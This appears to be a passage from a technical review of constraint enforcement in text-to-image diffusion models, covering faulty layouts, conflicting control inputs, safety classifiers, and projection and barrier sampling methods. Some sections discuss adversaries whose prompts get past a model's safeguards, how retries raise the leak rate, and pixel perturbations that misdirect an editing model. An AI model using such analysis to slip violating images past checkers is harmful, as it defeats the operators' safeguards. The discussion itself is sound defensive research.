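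The score used for selection also has to measure the constraint. On a benchmark of prompt accuracy, selecting for visual appeal lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583 and left the counting score unchanged at 0.616. Selecting with ImageReward, which accounts for the prompt, raised texture to 0.736 and counting to 0.679.

Selecting pictures with a detector becomes less reliable when the model rarely depicts what was requested. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of pictures with the requested dog and wrongly accepts 2% of those without it. If 60% of the model's pictures contain the dog, about 99% of accepted pictures do too. If only 1% contain it, only about 32% of accepted pictures do, because wrongly accepted pictures outnumber correctly accepted ones. Generating pictures until one passes doesn't change that proportion. These errors occur even when nothing has steered the model toward pictures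 that the detector wrongly accepts.

Diffusion Probe predicts image quality from early attention maps and uses the prediction only to choose which seeds to finish. If a tool also changed the latent to raise the predicted quality, its developers would have to measure the probe's accuracy again on the steered pictures.

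## Wrong, contradictory or tampered steering inputs

A layout tool can follow a box exactly and still put a dog in the wrong place if the box is wrong. A user may have drawn the box carelessly, or a language model may have proposed it. An input can also contradict the prompt, contain detail too fine for the model to represent, or include changes that someone made to mislead the model.

### Honest errors

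In *TOGBench*, Jeong, You and Kim (2026) tested how wrong layouts affect aerial pictures of ships, vehicles and other small objects. They used FLUX.1 with an added module that takes the layout as an image of filled boxes, coloured by type of object. For 100 scenes, they damaged one property of the layout at a time, generated new pictures, and used three detectors to compare the results with the *original* layout. In the table, 0 means the objects are as good as those in real photographs, and higher numbers are worse.

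| Change to the layout | Missing objects | Wrong position | Wrong type | Wrong size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 40% of boxes removed | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| All boxes rescaled by 1.6 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| All boxes relabelled | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The model mostly reproduced errors in the number and size of the boxes, while wrong labels had almost no measurable effect. Jeong and colleagues explain that an object a few pixels wide reveals little about its type, so the detectors often classify it from its surroundings. Detectors are therefore a poor test of whether the model followed a wrong label on a tiny object.

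Outlines carry more detail than boxes, so they leave more room for error. ControlNet, a widely used add-on for Stable Diffusion, takes a control image, such as a depth map, an edge drawing or a mask, and adds its own features to those of the U-Net. *When ControlNet Meets Inexplicit Masks* (2024) describes tests in which researchers gradually widened object masks. ControlNet kept following the inaccurate contours, and when the mask for an animal was a plain rectangle, it tended to draw a board. Training on degraded masks made ControlNet better at interpreting rough shapes but less faithful to contours, so developers have to decide in advance whether to treat an outline as an exact requirement or a hint.

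### Boxes proposed by language models

Some tools, including Stitch, have a language model plan the boxes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations*, measured how often such plans are wrong. Their benchmark contains prompts for pictures that illustrate simple arithmetic, such as seven apples and two more for "7 + 2 = 9". They tested LMD, with GPT-4o proposing the boxes, and wrote rules that detect three kinds of error in a layout. They then improved the instructions to GPT-4o and added 15 worked examples. Finally, they told GPT-4o which error the rules had found and let it try again, up to twice. The table gives percentages for 300 test prompts.

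| Version | Wrong number of objects in layout | Box extends outside picture | Unreadable layout | Correct counts in picture | Picture fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.7 | 18.7 | 2.0 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Better instructions | 27.0 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Better instructions and retries | 21.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 15.3 |

The share of layouts with a wrong count fell by half, but the share of fully correct pictures rose by only about three points, and each of those figures has a margin of error of about four points. Wang and colleagues conclude that many failures begin in the layout, but judging by their numbers, even more seem to begin later. In the last version, 79% of the layouts had the right number of objects, but only 26.7% of the pictures did, so at least half of all pictures had a wrong count even though their layout was right. A simple program that placed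 ready-made icons according to the exact specification was correct 98.3% of the time.

Layouts that pass these checks can still be monotonous. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) describes a test with 50 pictures from four sets of prompts, in which a language model tended to propose boxes with similar centres and sizes. This matters to anyone who needs varied pictures, for instance as training data.

### When inputs disagree

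When a starting layout and a prompt conflict, which one prevails depends on whether they disagree about the number of objects or about what the objects are. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) started three models from a partly noised grid of objects and used a prompt that asked for a different number. The models drew the number in the prompt in only 0.7% to 3.5% of the pictures and kept the number in the grid in 50% to 64%, after a correction for chance. When the prompt instead named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of the pictures.

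The test of number words against the grid was somewhat uneven, because the grid was applied only at the end of the steps in which number words have their effect. But large numbers have little influence on this model anyway. When Yue and Vance asked it for 25 objects instead of 12 from the same starting noise, the count changed about as much as it does with a new seed, and in no consistent direction.

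A reference image can also override an instruction. In 438 of the 1,241 tasks in *VIF-Bench* (2026), a reference image conflicts with an instruction about orientation, light, wind or pose. All eight generators tested followed instructions about light and wind less well when the reference showed something else. Pose conflicts affected Nano Banana, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, but made little difference to several open models.

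Two control images can also conflict. According to *AtteConDA* (2026), when a depth map and an edge map cover the same region, one may cancel the other or the local structure may collapse. Street scenes with many trees and poles are especially difficult.

### Weakening the control image

Suppose a user wants a toy dog holding a guitar but only has a depth map of a man holding one. The simplest remedy is to weaken ControlNet everywhere, but this also loosens its hold on the guitar, which the user wants to keep. Joung, Chae and Kim (2025), in *SemanticControl*, weaken it only where the two inputs disagree, without any training:

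1. Write a substitute prompt that fits the depth map, "a man is holding the guitar", run the model with it, and record the cross-attention maps.
2. Average the maps of the words that also fit the real prompt, "holding" and "guitar". This average sets ControlNet's strength at each location.
3. Generate the picture with the real prompt and these strengths. Wherever "man" received attention in the first run, add attention to "dog" and "plushie".

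With $A_{ui}$ again the attention that location $u$ gives to word $i$, the strength $\alpha_u$ and the added attention $\beta_u$ are

$$\alpha_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} A_{ui}, \qquad \beta_u = \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{replaced}} A_{ui}$$

Here $N$ is the number of shared words, $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of words for the new subject, and $\lambda$ is 3. Suppose the weights at a location on the guitar are 0.2 for "holding", 0.7 for "guitar" and 0.1 for "man". ControlNet's strength there is (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45. On the man's head, the weights might be 0.1 for "holding", 0.1 for "guitar" and 0.8 for "man". The strength there is then (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, and "dog" and "plushie" each gain 3 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.2.

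Joung and colleagues collected 201 mismatched pairs, each combining a picture of a person with a prompt for an animal or toy doing the same thing. With depth maps, the CLIP score for agreement with the prompt was 0.288 for ControlNet at full strength, 0.315 at a fixed strength of 0.4, and 0.332 for SemanticControl. SmartControl, which uses a trained module to predict the local strength, scored 0.319. With edge maps, human raters preferred SemanticControl at least 1.5 times as often as any alternative.

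None of the automatic scores in this comparison measures how closely the picture still follows the control image, and raters considered it only as one of three criteria. The method also swaps one dependence on a correct input for another, because results get worse when the substitute prompt doesn't fit the control image. Small differences in wording, such as "boy" instead of "man", did no harm. The method doesn't yet handle scenes with several subjects, for which suitable substitute prompts are much harder to write.

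### Training a model to satisfy both inputs

*BideDPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of conflict. In an input-level conflict, the control image contradicts the prompt, as when an edge map shows a car and the prompt asks for a boat. In a model-bias conflict, the two inputs are compatible, but the model is biased towards a different result. An outline might fit either a wolf or a dog, for instance, but the model nearly always draws a dog. A prompt alone can cause a similar problem if its concepts rarely occur together in the training data. For such prompts, *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2025) uses a language model to write a sequence of easier prompts for successive stages of denoising.

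BideDPO builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output. If the better picture satisfies both inputs and the worse one neither, the stronger training signal can drown out the weaker. Zhou and colleagues therefore use two separate pairs. In the first, both pictures follow the control image but only one matches the prompt. In the second, both match the prompt but one follows the control image more closely. The total loss weights the two parts by their current size:

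$$L = w\,L_{\text{text}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{control}}, \qquad w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{control}}}$$

If the text loss is 0.9 and the control loss 0.3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training concentrates on the prompt until the two losses are closer.

The test set, DualAlign, has 100 partly conflicting cases for each type of control image. A vision-language model judged whether each picture matched its prompt. For depth maps, the control error is the squared difference between the requested depth and the depth in the picture. For edges, the F1 score measures how well the requested and actual edges agree.

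| Model and control image | Matches the prompt, before → after | Follows the control image, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Union-Pro2, depth | 49% → 84% | error 177 → 164 |
| FLUX-Depth, depth | 76% → 91% | error 234 → 146 |
| Union-Pro2, edges | 34% → 68% | F1 0.42 → 0.61 |
| FLUX-Canny, edges | 33% → 73% | F1 0.40 → 0.45 |

Without a control image, FLUX matched 79% of the prompts in the depth test and 71% in the edge test. Conflicting edges had therefore cut the rate by about half before the extra training. Human judges confirmed the improvement for Union-Pro2 with depth maps, from 42% to 84%. A similar process produced the test cases and the training data, which may favour BideDPO, but the method also improved results on ordinary COCO prompts.

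Since both measures improved, satisfying one input doesn't always mean sacrificing the other. Training on only one kind of pair, however, favoured one input over the other. With text pairs alone, Union-Pro2 matched 88% of the prompts, but its depth error rose from 177 to 259. With control pairs alone, the error fell to 154, but only 59% of the pictures matched their prompts.

When two inputs truly contradict each other, no training can satisfy both, so any repair has to favour one. SemanticControl favours the prompt wherever the subjects differ. BideDPO sets the balance during training according to which loss is larger, which doesn't account for the requirement a particular user can't give up. If the toy dog has to fit a sticker that a printer has already cut to shape, relaxing the outline to draw a better dog makes the picture unusable. A tool with strict constraints would therefore need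 to be told which inputs are mandatory, and to stop or ask the user when they conflict with the prompt.

### Boxes smaller than a token

A correct box can still fail if it is too small. In FLUX.1, each layout token covers a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, so a box less than 16 pixels on its longer side has to share a token with its surroundings. A 12 by 12 pixel box inside a single cell fills 56% of it. If the same box is centered on the corner where four cells meet, it fills 14% of each, and all four tokens describe mostly background.

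The full TOGBench test has 500 aerial scenes with 4,459 objects, 77.3% of them smaller than a cell. Jeong and colleagues also found that the model attended little to the layout as a whole. Of the image tokens' attention, 72% went to other image tokens and only 6.6% to the layout tokens, although there were 2,500 of each.

To correct this, they multiply the weight of each layout token $j$ by a factor $g_j$. With $s_{ij}$ the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the new weight is

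$$A_{ij} = \frac{g_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k g_k\,e^{s_{ik}}}$$

A factor of 1.5 for all layout tokens should raise their share from 6.6% to about 9.5%, and the measured share was 9.3%. Cells with very small boxes receive an additional factor. A separate remedy changes training so that errors inside the boxes count three times as much as errors elsewhere.

The main score combines presence, position, type and size, and 100 means that detectors recognise the objects as well as real ones:

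| Method | Score | Relative time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.2 | 1.0 |
| Stronger classifier-free guidance | 70.7 | 1.0 |
| Double resolution | 75.4 | 4.9 |
| More attention to the layout | 80.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted training | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| More attention and weighted training | 85.3 | 1.0 |

Doubling the resolution helps because it makes many boxes larger than a cell. Increasing attention to a token shared by the object and the background can't separate the two, and too much attention lowers the score again. The combined method also drew fewer objects outside the layout than the default did, so extra objects don't explain its higher score.

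A tool can warn users about boxes smaller than a cell before it generates anything, but larger boxes can also fail. Izzo and colleagues found poor placement with the small boxes they tested, although even a square box covering 3% of a 512 by 512 image is 89 pixels wide.

### Photographs altered to mislead the model

The clearest evidence on tampering comes from research on preventing others from editing published photographs with diffusion models. In *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) make small changes to a photograph's pixels. These changes draw the editing model's cross-attention away from the region the prompt refers to and towards unrelated ones, and also disturb the model's noise predictions.

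The protection was tested on 200 images against three open editing models, using the prompt it was computed with and five new prompts for each. Given a prompt for storm clouds over the sea, the model turned the water into a field of grass and the boat disappeared. Given a prompt for purple grass, it turned the whole picture purple. With InstructPix2Pix, one of the three models, the edits of protected and unprotected photographs differed by 0.486 on the LPIPS measure for the original prompts and by 0.465 for the new ones. The protection therefore doesn't depend on knowing the exact prompt in advance.

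The changes may not be completely invisible. The protected photographs differed from the originals by 0.27 on LPIPS. The rival method that changed photographs least scored 0.01, but it also disrupted edits less. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of whether the protection survives compression or resizing, or works on a model other than the one they computed it for.

Still, the experiments show that a photograph can look ordinary to a person and yet misdirect a model's attention. This matters for feature injection, especially for methods such as MasaCtrl that also rely on attention maps to find the object. But the experiments show only that edits can be spoiled, which is easier than making a model produce a particular forbidden picture. A failed edit doesn't prove bad intent, because the photograph's owner may have protected it for good reasons.

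### What input checks can catch

Simple rules can check, with little computation, that a layout has the right number of boxes, that they lie inside the picture and that none is too small. They can also check how the boxes are placed relative to each other. For example, the program that Parolari and colleagues used to create layouts for their benchmark leaves room for the second object when it places the first, and tries again if the boxes don't satisfy a relation such as "left of". Such rules can't detect that the user meant a different place, or attached the box for the dog to the word "cat".

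The content of control images and references needs checking. A vision-language model could describe the image and compare the description with the prompt, which should catch an obvious conflict, such as an image of a man paired with a prompt for a dog. This would be less useful against model-bias conflicts, where the inputs are compatible and the problem appears only when the model generates the picture. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since its owner signed it, but it wouldn't detect misleading changes made to a photograph before then.

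When a check fails, the tool can reject the input, ask the user, or repair the input automatically. Automatic repair is convenient for a malformed box, but moving a box back inside the frame may move the dog away from where the user needs it.

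## Checking finished pictures and guaranteeing a constraint

A model can draw the wrong picture even when the box or control image is correct, so a service with a strict content constraint has to examine the finished pictures. It can run a checker on each one and discard those that fail. Some sampling methods offer a mathematical guarantee that every picture meets the constraint, but someone has to write the constraint as a formula, which is easy for the brightness of a region and much harder for the presence of a dog or a weapon.

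### Detectors and question-answering models

An object detector takes a phrase such as "a brown dog" and returns boxes with confidence scores. For C-Bench, Parolari and colleagues keep only the most confident box for each phrase and compare it with the requested box. This works for measuring placement, but it ignores a second dog elsewhere in the picture. A tool that must decide whether there is a dog at all also needs a minimum confidence. It will miss real dogs if the minimum is too high and accept things that only resemble dogs if it is too low.

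TIFA measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a second model filters out bad questions, and a third answers the remaining ones from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. For "a brown dog and a red ball", two questions might concern the dog and two the ball, so a picture without the ball could still score 0.5. To enforce a constraint, a service would have to require a correct answer to every question that matters rather than a high average score.

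Parolari and colleagues compared both tools with human judgment. They checked 640 generated pictures by hand and found that TIFA agreed well with their judgments overall, with minor discrepancies where the prompt assigned colours to objects. They drew boxes by hand on another 448 pictures, and the detector's boxes closely matched theirs, though the hand-drawn boxes were slightly more precise. They also altered the prompts and boxes step by step while keeping the pictures fixed, and the scores fell smoothly as the mismatch grew. These tests support using the tools to rank models, where errors on single pictures partly average out. A service that accepts or rejects individual pictures needs a different measurement, which is how often the checker passes a picture that breaks the rule.

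Newer vision-language models can answer more varied questions about a picture, but they still make elementary visual mistakes. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark of 544 simple text and image prompts, such as a request to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) report that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The benchmark draws on questions that some model had already got wrong, so error rates on ordinary pictures may be lower.

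When models fail at intuitive reasoning about a picture, the cause is often perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 24 models' 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Perception accounts for 53% and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The two most common specific causes are missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Either error could make a checker overlook a small weapon at the edge of a crowded scene.

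Asking the model again, or asking another model, doesn't always correct a wrong answer. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces the viewer while the eyes look to the left. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max, answered on all three tries that the person was looking toward the viewer. In another example, a model gave the correct answer but pointed to the wrong part of the image as its evidence. These examples don't show how common such errors are. Still, a layout tool could ask the model to mark where the dog is as well as confirm that it's there, and reject the picture if the mark falls outside the box.

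### Safety classifiers and people

A safety classifier scores a picture for nudity, violence or another category, and the service blocks pictures that score above a threshold. The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the category. In Kil and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-VL's labels differed from people's far more often for harassment than for sexual content.

A service needs to know both the share of violations its checker misses and the share of good pictures it rejects, because a single rate of disagreement with people combines the two. If 10 of 100 pictures contain nudity and the checker disagrees with people on 7 of the 100, it may have blocked 7 harmless pictures, which is a nuisance, or passed 7 of the 10 violations, which makes it nearly useless. Lowering the threshold for blocking a picture reduces the share of violations missed but raises the share of good pictures rejected.

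These comparisons use human judgments as the reference, but people disagree even about the simple spatial relations in PosEval. A written rule and several raters per picture would probably reduce, but not eliminate, disagreement about what counts as harassment or where the line falls between art and pornography.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a service has people examine 300 randomly chosen pictures and they find no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence solves

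$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The service can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below that. At 1%, a service that produces a million pictures a day would deliver 10,000 violations among them. If a large sample of $n$ pictures contains no violations, the upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures with no violations. A single violation among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

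The calculation assumes that the examiners miss nothing. If an automatic checker that catches only half of all violations examines the 300 pictures instead, the upper limit on the violation rate doubles to about 2%. The sample must also resemble the pictures that users will request. A clean result on everyday prompts puts no limit on the violation rate for adversarial prompts, and the high attack success rates on unprotected models show how much the two rates can differ.

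Measuring the checker's miss rate requires a different sample. If 1% of pictures violate the rule, 300 random pictures will contain about three violations, too few to show whether the checker misses 5% or 30% of them. To show at 95% confidence that the checker misses less than 1%, a service would need to test it on about 300 known violations, and it would have to catch every one. Those violations have to come from prompts that provoke them, so the measured miss rate may not hold for the rarer violations that ordinary prompts produce.

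### Generate, check, reject

Now take a checker that misses 5% of violations and rejects 2% of good pictures. How many bad pictures get through depends strongly on how many the model produces:

| Per 1,000 generated pictures | 10% violate | 90% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that pass | 5 | 45 |
| Good pictures that pass | 882 | 98 |
| Share of violations among pictures that pass | 0.6% | 31% |

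The first column might describe ordinary use, and the second an adversary who has found prompts that nearly always get past the model's other safeguards. The checker's error rates are the same in both columns and only the mix of pictures differs, as with a detector that checks for a dog the model rarely draws.

Retrying after a failed check is convenient for honest users, but it also gives an adversary more chances. With the adversary's prompts, a single attempt delivers a violation 4.5% of the time, a good picture 9.8% of the time, and otherwise nothing. If the service makes up to five attempts in total and stops when a picture passes, it delivers a violation to 17% of requests. If it retries without limit, the figure is 31%. One compromise is to stop after one or two failures and treat them as a warning about the prompt.

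A second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same two error rates but its errors are independent, only 0.25% of violations get past both checkers, and the share of violations among the adversary's passing pictures falls from 31% to 2.3%. If it misses the same violations as the first, that share doesn't improve. Independence shouldn't be assumed, since four models gave the same wrong answer in the gaze example. A service could measure how often the checkers miss the same violations by running both on a set of known violations and counting those that pass both. It also shouldn't check pictures with a checker that steered the sampling, because pictures optimised for that checker's score will pass more often than they should.

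### Projection onto an allowed set

The checker's errors matter because "nudity" has no exact definition that a computer can test. A requirement such as "the average brightness is 0.4" does. A computer can check it without error, and it can also calculate the smallest change that makes a picture comply. This calculation is called projection. With $C$ the set of allowed pictures, it returns the allowed picture nearest to $x$:

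$$P_C(x) = \arg\min_{y \in C} \lVert y - x \rVert^2$$

If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, their average is 0.5. To lower it to 0.4, projection subtracts 0.1 from each, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

The nearest allowed picture isn't necessarily a likely one. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, therefore constrain the model's probability distribution before sampling from it. Their constraints have the form $Az = k$, a list of weighted sums with required values. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the mean under the constraint is

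$$\bar\mu = \mu + \Sigma A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(k - A\mu)$$

Values that vary more take a larger share of the correction. Suppose the same three pixel values are the means of independent variables, and the third has four times the variance of each of the others. The corrected values are then 0.15, 0.35 and 0.70. Every sample from the constrained distribution satisfies the equation. The researchers tested the method on five image datasets with a required brightness, which standard models almost always failed to match. But the method needs its own training, so it can't simply steer an existing text-to-image model.

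Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced projected diffusion in 2024. After each denoising step of a trained model, the method replaces the noisy picture with the nearest allowed one. Its theoretical guarantees apply to convex sets, where every mixture of two allowed pictures is also allowed, such as the set of pictures with an average brightness of 0.4.

### Projection through the decoder

In Stable Diffusion the sampler works on a latent, while a constraint on brightness concerns pixels. Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, connect the two through the decoder $D$. At a sampling step, they decode the latent, measure how far the picture is from the allowed set, and change the latent by gradient descent to lower

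$$L(z) = g\big(D(z)\big) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert D(z) - D(z_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the distance to the allowed set and $z_t$ is the latent before the correction. The second term keeps the picture from changing more than necessary. The updates stop when the total falls below a preset tolerance. The method resembles backward guidance, except that the loss comes from the decoded picture instead of an attention map.

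Zampini and colleagues prove that the correction converges for convex sets if the latent space is smooth enough. Their clearest success was with microscope-like pictures of materials, in which a set number of pixels must be dark to represent pores. Projection is simple here because it only has to pick the right number of pixels and push them across the threshold between dark and light. The method met the requirement exactly. When Stable Diffusion was given the porosity only in the prompt, 31.6% of its pictures came within 10% of the target. Projection in a pixel-based model produced pictures with an FID more than twice that of the latent models.

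This constraint is not convex, although the paper describes it as convex. If exactly one pixel in a two-pixel picture must be below 0, then (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are both allowed, but their average, (0, 0), has no pixel below 0. The experiment and the ease of the projection therefore support the exact result, but the theorem does not.

The constraint can also come from an external simulator. In a second experiment, the pictures represented structures that had to deform in a prescribed way under pressure. Engineering software calculated how ten slightly altered copies of each structure would respond, and the differences between the responses showed which way to correct the latent. Five rounds of correction took about two and a half minutes. The squared error fell to 1.4, compared with 7.1 for the unconstrained model and 6.4 for the best earlier method. Only 5% of the shapes were physically invalid,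 compared with 55% and 20% respectively.

In the third experiment, Zampini and colleagues wanted the model to avoid Mickey Mouse. Since no formula describes him, they trained a classifier on 8,000 images to distinguish him from Jerry, the mouse in *Tom and Jerry*. Early in sampling, whenever the classifier recognised Mickey, they moved the latent until its features resembled Jerry's. Mickey still appeared in 10% of the pictures, compared with 33% for a baseline that tried to avoid him through conditioning. The same type of correction had met the pixel count exactly, but here it only made the unwanted character less frequent. Zampini and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the classifier's limited accuracy.

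### Where projection fails

Projection can also fail when the formula is exact. In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) generated proteins that had to fit inside a box, stay out of a cone-shaped space, and have realistic bond lengths and angles. Together, these requirements form a set that is not convex. A search for the nearest allowed point in such a set can get stuck, especially early in sampling, when the noisy structure is far from any real protein.

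| Method | Meets the box and cone constraint | Usable proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at every step, box and cone only | 100% | 0% |
| Projection at every step, bonds and angles included | never converged | 0% |
| Correcting the clean estimate | 100% | 97.8% |

When the box and cone were the only constraints, projection at every step moved many atoms onto the borders of the allowed space. All the results met the constraints, but none was a plausible protein. When the local requirements were added, the calculation didn't converge for any sample at any step.

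The method in the last row corrects predictions of the finished structure instead of projecting noisy structures. At each step the denoiser predicts the finished structure, an optimisation moves this prediction toward the allowed set, and the sampler adds noise again to reach the next step. The correction multiplies the distance to the allowed set by at most $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\eta}$, where $\eta$ reflects how much error to expect in the prediction and $\lambda$ is the weight of the constraint. With $\lambda\eta = 50$, at most a tenth of the distance remains. The weight rises during sampling and becomes infinite at the end, so the last correction is an exact projection.

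The analysis assumes that each point close to the allowed set has a single nearest allowed point. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for difficult protein constraints, so their evidence for those is experimental. In a second task, which required precise bonds to another molecule, all of the method's outputs met the bonding constraint, but only 21% were realistic enough to use. Three rival methods produced no usable protein in 31,000 attempts each. An output can meet its constraint and still be poor, as when a ruined picture satisfies "no nudity".

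### Predict, project, renoise

Correcting the clean estimate directly can leave visible seams. If a method brightens one region of a predicted picture, the rest doesn't adapt, and an edge appears around the region. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, instead look for a different *noisy* state whose clean estimate meets the constraint. With $c$ a function that is zero when the constraint holds and positive otherwise, and $d$ the denoiser's clean estimate, the method works as follows:

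1. Predict: take an ordinary sampling step to reach the noisy state $x_t$.
2. Project: starting from $x_t$, search for the state $x_t^*$ with the lowest value of $c(d(x))$.
3. Renoise: add fresh noise to the clean estimate $d(x_t^*)$ to return to the same noise level.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times before taking the next sampling step.

Every candidate passes through the denoiser, so the whole estimate can change together, in line with what the network learned from its training data. The fresh noise keeps the sampler from settling on the same few solutions.

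Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that an ideal version of this procedure, repeated indefinitely, gives exactly the distribution that comes from adding noise to allowed samples only, at each noise level. The ideal version draws a random sample from the allowed ones that could have produced the noisy state. This is too hard to compute, so the practical method uses a single estimate instead. More repetitions remove one part of the resulting error, but not the part caused by using a single estimate.

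The experiments covered two-dimensional points, global weather and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves, but no ordinary pictures. For the wave equation, 82.7% of the method's samples met the constraint within a small tolerance, compared with 1.0% for the best competing method. For the two-dimensional points, the figures were 79.0% and 31.6%. Without renoising, the method diverged on the wave equation. Correcting the clean estimate directly produced waves with sharp jumps, and none of these waves met the constraint.

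Despite its theorem, the method left a sixth to a fifth of the samples in violation of the constraint. This is manageable when the constraint is an equation, because a computer can evaluate $c$ on each finished sample and reject the failures. At a success rate of 82.7%, getting a valid sample takes 1.2 attempts on average. The checker misses no violations, even against an adversary. The method requires a differentiable constraint, and it currently handles equations but not inequalities.

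### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is positive or zero for allowed pictures and negative for all others. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, begin with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ large enough to admit the starting noise and shrink it to zero during sampling. With $k$ counting down to 0, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $\alpha$ a constant, each step must satisfy

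$$\tilde h_{k-1} \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k, \qquad \tilde h_k = h(x_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

If $\alpha\Delta t$ is at most 1 and $\tilde h$ starts at or above zero, $\tilde h$ never falls below zero. At the end $\varepsilon$ is zero, so $h$ itself is at least zero and the picture is allowed. This argument works for any allowed set, convex or not.

Suppose a pixel value must finish at 0 or higher, so that $h(x) = x$. The pixel starts at −2, and over four steps the tolerance shrinks from 2 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding the tolerance to the pixel value gives $\tilde h$, which starts at −2 + 2 = 0 and must not fall below 0, so after one step the pixel must be at −1.5 or higher. If the model would move it to −1.8, the method adds 0.3. If the model moves it to −1.2, the method adds nothing and $\tilde h$ is 0.3. With $\alpha\Delta t = 0.5$, $\tilde h$ must then be 0.15 or higher after the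 second step, when the tolerance is 1, so the pixel must be at 0.15 − 1 = −0.85 or higher.

The computer generates the random noise for each step, so the method can draw the noise first and then apply the smallest correction that works for that noise. Gadginmath and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the corrections change the distribution of pictures, in which a correction counts for less when the noise is strong. The derivation assumes each correction is fixed before the noise is drawn, so the limit is better seen as a reason to make corrections early than as a guarantee.

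Applying the main theorem to real constraints also involves an approximation, because the method treats $h$ as a straight line over each step to find the correction quickly. This is exact for the pixel above, but not for a constraint on squared distance such as $h(x) = e - \lVert x - x^*\rVert^2$, which Gadginmath and colleagues use to make a region match a reference image $x^*$. That function curves downward, so the straight line always overestimates it, and the method can treat the constraint as met when it isn't. The largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how the tolerance shrank, while the final tolerance $e$ was 0.005. Later steps can correct early errors, but an error in the last step remains in the picture.

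Gadginmath and colleagues nevertheless observed no violation in any finished sample. In their main picture experiment, a model that generates bedrooms had to include a given 50-by-70-pixel window at a given position. The rest of the room adapted to the window. Sampling took about 13% longer, and the area outside the window kept about 90% of its usual variety. They generated 500 pictures with each way of shrinking the tolerance. Because of the approximation, the results on finished pictures matter as well as the theorem, and 500 successes alone would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%. Evaluating $h$ on every finished picture would show whether each one meets the constraint, and would take almost no extra computation.

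They also compared the method with projection at every step, using a constraint that darkened the lower third of the picture. Projection produced what looked like a strip of black tape across the bedroom, while the barrier method produced dark furniture. Another test allowed either of two windows but not a blend of them, so the constraint was not convex. The starting noise determined which window appeared, and the method drew that window within the tolerance every time.

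Switching the corrections off for the last 5% of the run left the window looking the same. Switching them off for the last 30% removed the thin bars between the panes, and switching them off for the last 60% removed the landscape behind the glass. With corrections only in the first 10%, a headboard appeared in place of the window. This was a single seed, but it shows that early corrections alone can't determine the details, even if they determine the rough structure.

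### The guarantee and the latent

All of these successes were in pixel space. When Gadginmath and colleagues applied the barrier to Stable Diffusion 1.5 through the decoder, a distinct region appeared in the right place, but the window was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the wall. They attribute this to the decoder, which can turn different latents into similar pictures and doesn't reproduce images exactly.

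That explanation is incomplete. If $h(D(z)) \ge 0$ holds for the final latent, the decoded picture meets the constraint by definition, whether or not anyone could reverse the decoder. The final latents evidently did not satisfy it, probably because the decoder makes the straight-line approximation much worse, and perhaps also because no latent decodes to that exact window. Zampini and colleagues may have succeeded with Stable Diffusion because they repeated their correction until the decoded picture complied, and because a great many pictures have the right number of dark pixels, while very few contain one particular window.

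Gadginmath and colleagues suggest a final correction in pixel space after decoding. For a fixed region, this can simply mean pasting in the required pixels, as PromptPack does to protect parts of an edited picture. The sampling method then only has to make the surroundings fit the pasted region.

### From equations to "contains no weapon"

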